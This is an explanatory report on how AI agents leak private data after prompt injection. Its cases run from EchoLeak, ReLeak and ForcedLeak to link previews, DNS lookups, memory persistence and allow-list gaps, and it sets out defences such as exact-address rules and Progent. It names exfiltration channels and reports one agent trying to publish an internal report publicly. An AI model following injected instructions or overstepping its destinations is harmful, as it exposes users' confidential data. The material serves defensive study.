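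The page's content security policy blocked requests to the attacker's server but allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, which Bing's servers then fetch and analyse. The victim's browser sent its image request to Bing, and Bing requested the attacker's address, which contained the email's title. The policy did not block Bing's request because it controls only the browser's requests.

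Bing and the Teams service in EchoLeak both acted as **relays**, trusted services that pass requests on to destinations the permission system did not check. Security engineers have known this kind of weakness for more than a decade as server-side request forgery. Searching by image normally involves fetching a picture from an address the user supplies, so Bing could be trustworthy in the ordinary sense and still pass data to an outsider. Varonis recommends that security teams check their allow-lists for services that fetch content from user-supplied addresses.

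A trusted domain can also expose data without passing it on, by storing it where an attacker can read it. In January 2026 Willison described a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant whose policy allowed images from a Google domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can save data contained in a request. An email with injected instructions made the assistant send the contents of dozens of messages, including financial and medical ones, to the attacker's form. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

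### Cleaning that runs after display begins

Another of Microsoft's defences against SearchLeak was to wrap Copilot's answer in a marker that makes the browser treat everything inside as plain text. The browser therefore does not request an image when its address appears inside the marker.

The software added this marker only when the answer was complete. But Copilot, like most chat products, displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it. The browser rendered each piece as it arrived, so it sent the request to Bing before the answer was finished. The marker then turned the image into text, so the finished answer looked properly cleaned even though the request had already been sent.

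Engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. A faster cleaning step would not reliably fix the problem if it still ran after rendering had begun. Varonis concludes that software should clean the output when rendering it and treat the stream as untrusted until then.

Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, rates SearchLeak critical, with a score of 6.5, and lists it as not exploited. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and attributes the moderate score to the click the attack required. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gave NVD's score as 7.5, but The Next Web reports that the NVD entry also lists 6.5.

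### Link previews in messaging apps

When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers request the page to show a preview with its title and a picture below the message. If an agent has written private data into the link's address, the preview request delivers that data to the site's owner even if nobody clicks the link. Willison (2024) highlighted this risk in *21st August 2024* and relayed advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who pointed out that software posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

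Rehberger later found the problem in a connector that Anthropic had published to let agents use Slack. The *Security Advisory* on his blog, Embrace The Red, considers a connector that can post only in one private channel. A user might reasonably allow such posts without approving each one, since only members of the channel can read them. In one demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to analyse a file that contained hidden instructions. The agent took a secret key from another file and posted a link containing it. Slack then contacted the outside server to build the link's preview.

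The permission rule was accurate about who could read the channel, but it did not cover the servers Slack would contact because of the message. An approval prompt might have helped, since an attentive person could have noticed the key in the message's link. But the person would also have needed to know that posting a link can send its address to the site's owner.

Anthropic archived the connector on 29 May 2025, two days after Rehberger reported the flaw, although he did not know whether the two were related. Anthropic no longer maintains it and does not plan to patch it. When Rehberger wrote his advisory, people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. Anyone still using it can disable previews with two settings in the code, which stopped the requests in his tests. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) lists a score of 9.3 from the security firm VulnCheck, while Rehberger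 scored the flaw 7.5. VulnCheck used version 4.0 of the scoring system, so its score is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak.

The same thing can happen when the user is the only person in the conversation. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found in early 2026 that OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. A reply to the user was enough to trigger a preview. OpenClaw's documentation from around April 2026 still listed previews as on by default, with a setting to disable them.

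### An approval prompt that came too late

Notion, a program for writing and sharing documents, includes an assistant that can edit a user's pages. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a user who uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks the assistant to update a page for tracking candidates. Hidden instructions in the résumé make the assistant add an image to the page whose address contains the page's text.

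Notion AI then displayed a warning asking whether the user trusted the outside site. The address in the warning included some of the data. But Notion had already saved the edit, and the user's browser had requested the image as soon as it appeared on the page. The attacker's log received salary expectations, comments on candidates and hiring goals whether the user accepted or refused.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software makers. HackerOne closed the report five days later as not applicable, apparently before anyone at Notion had seen it. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and Notion deployed a fix that night. Low Orbit Security's *Radar #17* (2026) also reports that Notion fixed the flaw after the disclosure.

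The fix that Notion confirmed to PromptArmor covers document edits. PromptArmor had also found that Notion Mail's drafting assistant could load outside images in an email draft, but Notion did not mention this when it confirmed the fix. This assistant had access to less data, since it appeared to read only the Notion sources that a user named in the request.

### When the decision has to be made

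The Notion user was asked a relevant question and had enough information to answer it, but by then the answer could not change the outcome. A permission decision can prevent exposure only if it comes before the first automatic request. In Notion AI, that means before the program adds the image to the page. In Copilot, it means before the browser receives the image's address, which may happen while Copilot is still writing its response.

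This is a drawback for products that display answers as the model writes them. The software could hold back the whole answer until a check is complete, but then the user has to wait. It could instead show the text immediately and hold back only the images. PromptArmor similarly recommended that Notion stop loading outside images in the assistant's edits without the user's explicit approval. If answers often include images, users could see many approval prompts, and Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve requests they should refuse.

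Fixed rules do not depend on the user's attention. Microsoft (2025) lists automatic blocking of known exfiltration methods among its defences, alongside user consent. Such blocking can miss methods that are not yet known. Microsoft published that description in July 2025, and eleven months later Varonis disclosed a path through Bing that the blocking had not covered.

Reading an agent's answer is a poor substitute for checking the requests it causes. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically preview web addresses. In its local setup, an attacker could cause an unintended outbound request with a probability of about 0.89. The agents' answers still looked harmless, and checks of their text missed 95% of the successful attacks. Monitoring network traffic produced no false alarms in the control runs. But a monitor that only records requests detects a leak after it has happened,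 so a permission system would have to hold each request until it had checked the destination.

With a link preview, the request comes from the messaging company's servers, which the agent's permission system doesn't control. The permission system can therefore stop the request only before the agent posts the message. It can check whether previews are off, and it may reasonably allow a message without a preview while blocking the same message with one, even though both have the same named recipient.

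For a similar reason, the permission system has to check any image address in the agent's note before the agent saves the note to the project page. If the address contains private data, each of the 8 team members' browsers will request that address when the team member opens the page. This may happen several days later, when the agent may not be running.

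## Exposure when content is fetched, saved or published

Some tool calls don't look like messages. Opening a web page looks like reading, saving a document looks like filing, and a note in an agent's own memory has no outside recipient. A permission system that decides by the type of action may let all of these run without asking for approval, but whether data gets out depends on what happens after the call.

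| What the agent does | Target in the tool call | What happens next | Who may obtain the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a web page | The page's address | The tool sends the address to the site's server | The site's operator |
| Saves a document | A folder that belongs to the user | Background software processes the file and may contact servers it links to | The operators of those servers |
| Writes to a shared page or code repository | The page or repository | The site shows the text to everyone with access | A team, a company or the whole internet |
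| Stores a note in its memory | The agent's own storage | The agent retrieves the note in a later session | Whoever sees the results of that session |

An action can belong in more than one row. For example, the weekly note on the project page is published to the team, and the search assistant can retrieve it later.

### Fetching a page also sends a request

Opening a page or loading an image sends its address to the site's server, so an agent that puts private data in the address gives that data to the site's operator. This happens even if nothing appears on anyone's screen, because the agent's tool makes the request itself.

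Calling a tool that opens pages "read-only" is misleading, because opening a page can send information out. The Model Context Protocol's read-only hint may still be accurate for such a tool, since opening a page usually changes nothing on the site. The protocol's separate "open world" hint, which covers dealing with outside parties, is more relevant here.

Most fetches are harmless. If an agent opens a supplier's public price list, the supplier learns only that someone looked at it. A permission system that treated every fetch as an outgoing message would interrupt a research task dozens of times, mostly for pages like the price list. As with images, the danger comes from addresses the agent writes itself.

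Atlassian's agent, Rovo, works across the company's task tracker, Jira, and its shared-document tool, Confluence. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described a prompt injection that led Rovo to send the contents of tickets and documents to an outside website. Rovo sent the data through the tool it uses to open web pages, and nobody had to approve the request. A user who returned to the chat later would see the ticket updates they had asked for and no sign of the leak.

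The attack worked even if an organisation had turned off web search for Rovo, because the setting disabled searching but not the tool for opening search results. An administrator who turned search off could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer contacted outside sites. Since the risk came from any tool able to make a web request, administrators need a setting that covers every tool with an outside connection, whatever the product calls it.

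PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number, but heard nothing more despite following up for over two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published, and Atlassian does not appear to have announced a fix since.

Atlassian did fix a different Rovo flaw, called RovoBlast, which Varonis made public on 7 August. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, that attack started when an employee clicked a link that put an outsider's instructions into Rovo's chat box, whereas the instructions in PromptArmor's attack were in content that Rovo read. RovoBlast then used Rovo's research agent, which can browse any website, to retrieve internal material and post it outside the company in a single run. Because one agent did everything, the employee had fewer chances to notice a problem, and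 the logs resembled those of ordinary research.

The two flaws let data out by similar routes, but the fix for RovoBlast is not evidence that Atlassian has closed the path PromptArmor found. Customers cannot remove Rovo entirely. Varonis advised them to disable browsing agents they don't use and to keep Rovo from accessing legal, personnel and financial material. Restricting what Rovo can read should limit the damage from either flaw, because it reduces the data Rovo could send out.

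ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, exposed data through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in a similar way. Deep Research reads websites and connected accounts, then writes a report. Radware's researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to the feature. When the account's owner asked for research on recent emails, the agent followed the instructions, collected personal details from the mailbox and opened a web address that contained them. Radware had reported the flaw to OpenAI in June, and OpenAI fixed it before the disclosure.

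In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so the employer could at least have recorded it. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the user's computer or the employer's network, so the employer's firewall could not inspect it and its traffic logs could not record it. Only OpenAI could have checked the address before the agent opened it. A company that uses such an agent therefore depends on the provider to prevent leaks and, in most cases, to detect them.

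### ReLeak and three exits from Copilot

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, which had found EchoLeak under its former name, Aim Labs, disclosed three more ways for data to leave Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) describes all three attacks as "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to click on anything.

Like EchoLeak, all three attacks begin with an unread email containing hidden instructions, which Copilot follows when the employee asks it an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection blocked none of them. The attacks differ in how the data gets out.

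| Where Copilot put the data | What sent it out | When it left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the address of an image in its answer | The employee's browser, by way of Bing | When the browser loaded the image | 15 November 2026 |
| In a link inside a saved document | Microsoft's own servers, while processing the file | One to eight minutes after the conversation ended | 11 November 2026 |
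| In code that it ran | The code sandbox | When the code ran | 17 September 2026 |

The image route used Bing as a relay, as SearchLeak had, but needed no click from the victim. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by the time Varonis published it in June, and Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, so the earlier fix seems to have left another way to use Bing as a relay.

The document route is the clearest example of an action that looks like saving. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and store them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage and sharing services. The attack made Copilot create a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Such services routinely process new files in the background, for example to make previews or index text for search. When Microsoft's software processed the file, the data went to the outside server.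 Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

An approval prompt would probably not have helped. It would have asked whether Copilot could save a file to the employee's own storage, which in effect made the employee the named recipient. Most people would agree to that. The employee also could not have prevented the leak by being careful with the file afterwards, because the leak did not depend on anyone opening it.

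Lampson's rule that the customer must trust or confine every called program applies to this background software too. Microsoft's file processing was not malicious but, like Bing, it contacted a server an outsider had chosen. The software could have been blocked from contacting outside servers while it handled files an agent had written, or Copilot could have removed links to those servers before saving the files.

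The sandbox route used Copilot's code interpreter rather than a file or image. The interpreter runs short Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the harm they can do. According to Antipov, Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the sandbox has no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Cato's researchers got past this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

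Permission to run code in a sandbox usually depends on that guarantee. If a program can't contact anyone, there is little reason for a permission system to check what it does with private data. Once the isolation fails, the same permission lets the program send the data anywhere. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) warns software developers that a documented block on outbound traffic failed. A company can rely less on documentation by testing the isolation itself, though customers of a hosted product may have limited means to do so. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but Cato has not confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

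Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6, raised from 7.4. It fixed that flaw first, 28 to 50 days after Cato's report, depending on when in the reporting period Cato sent it. Fixing the Bing route took 87 to 109 days. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The image and document flaws did not yet have public scores when Cato published.

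Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks, so ReLeak is evidence only that harm was possible. An attack might also be hard to find in a company's records. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) suggests that investigators match the suspicious email with the employee's request to Copilot and the outgoing request that followed. This could work for the image route if investigators check the contents of requests to Bing as well as looking for unfamiliar sites. For the document route, the employee's browser made no such request, and the relevant record would be on Microsoft's servers.

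Cato's researchers directed AI agents to help find the flaws. The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Attackers could do the same, which makes it riskier to assume they won't find an obscure way to get data out. Data also has more ways to leave Copilot as Microsoft adds features. Displaying images, creating files and running code each needed a separate fix.

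### Publishing to a wider audience

An agent can also expose data, without any hidden request or relay, by writing it somewhere that more people can read than the user intended. For example, one user's account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, often contains both private and public repositories (collections of files). Whichever kind the agent writes to, the named recipient is a repository that belongs to the user.

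In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent using GitHub's official connector could be made to publish a user's private information. Anyone can file an issue, a public comment about a problem, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions. When the user asked the agent to look through the repository's open issues, the agent read the instructions and collected information from the user's private repositories. It then put that information in a pull request, or proposed change, on the public repository, where anyone on the internet could have read it. The information included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

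A user might want the agent to make each of these kinds of call, since programmers use the connector to read issues, consult private code and propose changes. The program in the demonstration asked for approval of individual calls by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to always allow them. Willison pointed out that this one connector supplied all three of his ingredients for data theft.

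A check on who owned the destination would have allowed the pull request, since the user owned both repositories. Myers and Liskov's rule gives a different answer. Suppose that only the user may read the private repository, while everyone may read the public one. Text that combines material from both keeps the stricter limit:

{user} ∩ everyone = {user}

People other than the user can read the public repository, so the rule forbids the write. To apply the rule, the permission system needs information on where the text came from and whether the destination is public. The destination's visibility is easier to get because GitHub stores it as a setting. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing the connector's server, since the server receives a valid request from an authorised user. The agent's side has to supply the text's origin.

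An agent can publish content to the wrong audience even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the second attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

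Both destinations would have made the report available, but only the internal drive limited who could read it. The public site may have looked like a sensible substitute if availability was all that mattered. The user probably didn't mention the limit on readers, because choosing an internal drive implied it. People regularly leave such conditions unstated when they instruct colleagues, who know that a company report doesn't belong on a public website.

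Anthropic describes the incident only briefly and does not say what the report contained, so it is hard to tell how much harm publication would have done. The company also chose this example itself and does not say how often this type of mistake happens. Still, the incident took place during real work, unlike the researchers' demonstrations, and it shows a limit of defences against prompt injection, because even a perfect detector of malicious instructions would have found none. Only a check on the destination, or on how the new audience differed from the old one, could have stopped the report from going out.

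Claude Code now checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code to it because, according to Anthropic, the same operation may be routine in one repository and a leak in another. The check provides one downstream fact at the time of the decision, but it can't account for an owner who later makes a private repository public, along with everything the agent has written there. That change would need its own check, as would a new subscriber to the project page.

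Publishing is harder to undo than most mistakes with files. An agent can delete a public page within a minute, but it can't recall copies that search engines or strangers have already made. This is a reason to be stricter about making text public than about saving it privately, even when the text seems harmless.

### Retrieval by another person

Data can also stay where the agent put it until someone finds it, and company search assistants have made finding it more likely. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts say the problem is how much those permissions cover, as John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. A company may have given all its staff access to a folder years ago without much consequence, because hardly anyone knew the folder existed. An assistant can find a planning document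 there in response to a simple question.

In a case like this, the access controls work correctly at every step. The employee has permission to read the document, the assistant respects that permission, and the answer goes only to the employee. The mistake is in the permissions, which are wider than the document's author realised. Blocking the answer would be hard to justify on access rights alone.

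If an agent saves a summary of a salary review in a folder that 400 people can open, the summary is exposed immediately, even if nobody reads it for months. Before allowing the save, a permission system could compare the people who can open the folder with those who can open the original review. It could do this even though no one can predict which employee will ask the assistant the relevant question. The system would need to check who can read an internal destination rather than rely on the label "internal", because hundreds of people inside the company may have access to the destination but should not see the text.

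### Retrieval from the agent's own memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Software saves these notes as **memory** and later adds some of them to the text the model reads. An agent with memory can leak data much as Lampson's remembering service did, but by accident.

Suppose Ana asks the company's agent to check a budget on Monday, and the agent saves her salary to memory as a useful fact. On Friday, Dev asks the same agent to write the weekly note, and it retrieves the figure as background for a sentence about costs. Saving the figure involved no outside recipient, and retrieving it looked like the agent reading its own notes. When the agent posts the note to the project page, nothing in the call indicates that the figure came from Ana. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this leak, but not one in which Ana asks for the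 weekly note herself and overlooks the figure.

Memory can also preserve an attacker's instructions. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger, who found the link-preview flaw in the Slack connector, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that combines persistence in its memory with data exfiltration. He calls this kind of attack SpAIware, a name he had used in 2024 for a demonstration with ChatGPT. In that demonstration, instructions planted in memory caused the app to send out the user's later conversations, including those unrelated to the original malicious content.

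Rehberger reported the Copilot flaws to Microsoft in 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed them. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), a record of the flaw published in March, lists a medium severity score of 5.3, although Microsoft rates it critical. It lists no known exploitation. It rates the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity as none, but a planted memory is arguably an unauthorised change to the user's data. None of the listed ratings measures how long an attack keeps working, which is the main thing memory adds to an attack.

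Varonis found another case soon afterwards. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, its CoSnitch attack on Copilot combined malicious links with lasting changes to memory, and Microsoft fixed that flaw on its servers too.

Memory creates a problem for permission systems that assess each session as a whole. Such a system may detect that an agent has read an untrusted email and block it from sending private data for the rest of that session. But if the agent saves the email's instructions to memory on Monday, it can open the private data on Friday in a new session that appears to contain nothing untrusted. Deleting the email in between does not remove the instructions from memory. The permission system would have to record where each note came from and apply the same restrictions whenever the agent retrieves it. It would also have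 to keep that record when the agent summarises or merges its notes, which agents often do to save space.

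## Rules about destinations, commands and exact addresses

The simplest way to block a path that data might take is to write a fixed rule against it. A rule can restrict where an agent's output goes, though it can't account for everything other software will do with that output.

### How a rule-based check works

A rule-based check, such as Claude Code's permission rules, compares each tool call with a list and allows it, asks a person or denies it. A rule can match the tool's name, the start of a command, an email address or a web domain, and a default applies if no rule matches. Listing the permitted destinations and blocking the rest is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because an outsider can register a new domain in minutes and no list of forbidden domains will contain it.

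This kind of check gives the same call the same decision every time, so a company can test its rules before relying on them. The comparison takes almost no time and needs no second model. An auditor can read the list afterwards and find the rule that let a particular call through. In its security guidance for companies, OpenAI asks for controls of this sort, which stay effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned and allow its actions to be audited.

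However, a rule can only match what is in the call. A rule that allows a destination by name works only if the name determines who will read the data. Researchers have disclosed several flaws that let data reach an outsider even though the named destination was on the allowlist.

### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer and sales records, and its Agentforce product lets companies run agents on those records. Many companies also use a Salesforce web form where the public can submit their details as potential customers, or "leads", and the form puts whatever they type straight into the company's records.

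In 2025 the security company Noma found that an outsider could put instructions in this form. When an employee later asked an agent about the lead, the agent followed the outsider's instructions along with the employee's. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agent looked up sensitive information about other leads and sent it out in a request for an image. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity score as 9.4.

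Salesforce had an allow-list of domains from which a page could load images. The image's domain was on the list, but its registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy it. Researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*. The browser's check worked as intended and allowed the request to a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled.

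An allow-list entry records a judgment about who controls a domain. That judgment may have been right when the entry was added, but the entry stays the same if the domain changes owners. A company can reduce this risk by removing old entries and regularly checking that it still controls the remaining domains, but it has to keep doing so for as long as it uses the list.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce bought the domain back and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. This control, called Trusted URLs, was meant to stop agents from sending data to addresses that customers had not approved.

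### Data in a name lookup

A year later, another group of researchers, Zenity Labs, got data past that control. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they published a set of flaws called SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. The attack began with the same public form and did not require the victim to click on anything. The data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find each other.

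Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's name. It sends the name to a DNS server, and the query usually passes from server to server until it reaches one the domain's owner chose. The owner can put almost any text at the front of a name and still receive queries about it. If that text includes private data, the owner can read the data in the query, even if no program requests a page or an image from the site.

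In SalesBleed, this technique evaded the part of Trusted URLs that removes unapproved addresses from an agent's output. Zenity's researchers extracted company names and deal sizes in their demonstration, but said an outsider could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce fixed the gap on 18 August.

People who write rules about destinations tend to think of web requests and emails, not name lookups. Looking up a name feels like a preliminary to communication, much as opening a page feels like reading. But a rule covers only the kinds of traffic its software inspects, so "the agent can contact only approved sites" may be true of web requests and false of the lookups that precede them.

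### The right domain and the wrong account

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger disclosed an attack path that existed even though the domain was trustworthy, its owner had not changed and the software inspected the right traffic. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* is about the sandbox in which Anthropic's Claude runs programs. Anthropic had recently given these programs network access, and by default they could reach only a short list of domains, mostly for downloading standard software packages. The list also included the domain through which programs use Anthropic's own services.

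One of those services stores files for customers. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to analyse a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude copied the user's most recent conversation into a file and uploaded it to Anthropic with the attacker's access key, so the file went into the attacker's account. According to Anthropic's documentation, a single upload can contain up to 30 megabytes, much more than fits in a web address.

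The list identified the recipient only as Anthropic. It did not check the key, which determined who could read the file. Any service that stores data for many customers behind one domain creates the same problem, as Google Forms did in the Superhuman AI flaw. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would require the rule to check the account too.

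Anthropic initially closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's safety. On 30 October it told Rehberger that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a process mistake. Its documentation already warned of the general risk and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. This is a lot to expect of users who have chosen a setting described as limited to package managers.

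The same gap appeared in another Anthropic product less than three months later. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who gives Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, access to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that Cowork also allowed traffic only to listed domains to protect against data theft, and that the list included Anthropic's own domain.

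Allow-lists are still useful despite these cases. Each list blocked most of the internet, and the researchers had to find an exception. But when a domain serves many people, a list entry needs to be more specific than the domain, and the list's owner has to keep the list up to date.

### Loading only addresses that are already public

OpenAI took a different approach for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published in January, describes a rule about exact web addresses. It works as follows:

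1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, whether for a page or an image, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it without asking.
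4. If it is not, the software treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning, which includes the address and explains that it may contain information from the conversation.

OpenAI's rule depends on whether an address could contain the user's private data, while a domain list depends on whether the site is reputable. If the crawler found an address without any knowledge of the user, nobody is likely to have built it from the user's email. The site's reputation hardly matters, so an agent may load a page from an obscure blog if its address is in the index, but it must not automatically load an address on a famous site if someone has added a customer's name to the end.

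The exact-address rule also deals with redirects, which OpenAI gives as one reason that lists of trusted sites are not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to another address. If the permission system checks only the first domain, an agent can start at a trusted site and end up sending the data to an outsider's server. A redirect resembles a relay, except that the agent's own software makes the second request. The rule doesn't require the permission system to predict where the request will end, because an address that contains private data is unlikely to be in the index, whether or not the site redirects the request.

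In the project-page example, this rule would suit the images in the weekly note. It would allow the address of a logo that has been on the company's public website for years, but not an image address into which the agent had written Ana's salary, even if both images came from the same server.

### What a public address can still reveal

OpenAI says the rule is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It says the rule does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. An agent can still load a public page, read an injection there and then leak data by another route, such as an email. OpenAI therefore combines the rule with training against prompt injection, monitoring and other controls.

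The rule still allows a smaller leak of the kind it is meant to prevent. Each address in the index may be harmless, but an agent's choice of which one to load can depend on private data, which makes it an implicit flow in Denning's sense. For example, if an outsider's site has a separate public page for each letter and digit, the order in which an agent opens the pages can spell out a word. Rehberger described this kind of leak in 2023, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI's technical paper on the rule acknowledges it too.

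The amount that leaks is limited. If an agent chooses among *N* public pages, one request can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits of information. For 26 letters and 10 digits:

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits, or one character per request

Without the rule, a single address could contain whole sentences. The rule is therefore an example of Lampson's suggestion to limit how much a channel can carry when closing it completely would be impractical. A limit of one character per request protects a long contract much better than a short login code. Rehberger proposed making the agent reuse a saved copy of a page, or preventing it from visiting the same address twice in a session, but said some data could still get out.

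The rule also works only where developers apply it. According to Rehberger, OpenAI added an earlier address check to ChatGPT in December 2023 but left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps, and he found ways around it. More protections followed around August 2025. In a large company, many teams build features that load web content, and one team that doesn't know about the check can reintroduce the vulnerability.

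OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many leaks the rule prevents or how many harmless addresses fail it. New pages, private sharing links and search results on a company's website would often be missing from a public index, so some people probably see warnings regularly. An address can be missing without containing secrets, so the warning is a weak sign of danger in those cases.

OpenAI has a stricter set of rules, called Lockdown Mode, for people at higher risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that in this mode ChatGPT browses only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An outsider therefore cannot learn even which page the agent chose. The mode also turns off Deep Research and the agent that controls a browser. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's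 caution that data may still leak through connected apps and undiscovered techniques. OpenAI says that most people do not need Lockdown Mode, and few would want to give up so many features for ordinary work.

### Rules for each task

A general list has to cover everything a user might ask for, so it tends to permit much more than any one task requires. For example, an agent that sometimes sends email doesn't need permission to do so while it summarises a document. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a separate set of rules for each task.

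Progent's rules use a simple policy language. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as matching an exact value, staying below a numerical limit or fitting a text pattern. The software checks the rules that forbid before those that allow, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, the agent normally receives a message explaining why, so that it can try another way to finish the task.

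In the main example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, sent to the user on Slack. By the time the agent has read the emails, its policy contains four rules:

| Tool | Condition for allowing the call |
|---|---|
| Search emails | The sender is Alice and the subject is the one the user gave |
| Read emails | The call asks for the 20 most recent |
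| Look up Slack details | None |
| Send a Slack message | The recipient is the user's own account; the message can contain anything |

One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary on Slack as the user wanted.

A language model writes the first policy using only the user's request and the list of tools, so no outsider has had a chance to influence it. The policy often has to change later because the agent learns what the task involves as it works. In the example, the agent could not have known that it would need Slack until it read Alice's email. But if the agent can gain permissions because of what an email says, an outsider could use an email to give it permissions it should not have.

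Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. If the model proposes a new policy P′, the software applies it automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Every call that the new policy allows must be one that the old policy already allowed. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, searches for a call that breaks this requirement, and Progent asks for approval if the solver finds one. Limiting Slack messages to the user's account needs no approval, because it only removes permissions. Adding the tool that reads emails needs approval, because the old policy did not allow that tool.

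Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the material contains prompt injections. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the agent and also wrote the policies.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
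| Updates, with a careful person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second set of tests, called ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent stayed about as useful as before on both sets of tests. An older defence that removed whole tools before the agent started was less secure and blocked more legitimate work, which suggests that conditions on arguments are worth adding. Attacks succeed less often against newer models, even without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the success rate was 6.8% with no defence and 0.5% with Progent.

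The result for automatic approval is the most informative because it does not depend on a careful user. Most of the protection came from the first policy. Only 6% of the later updates expanded the agent's permissions, so a person reviewing those expansions would have had few to read. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who always notices an outsider's address, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were not that reliable.

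The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks in which the injection made the agent recommend a different hotel. They considered these outside Progent's scope because the agent needed permission to recommend hotels anyway. They also excluded attacks on the agent's text answers, so Progent would not have stopped EchoLeak. When Progent is installed as a go-between for an existing product, it also cannot check tools that are built into the agent.

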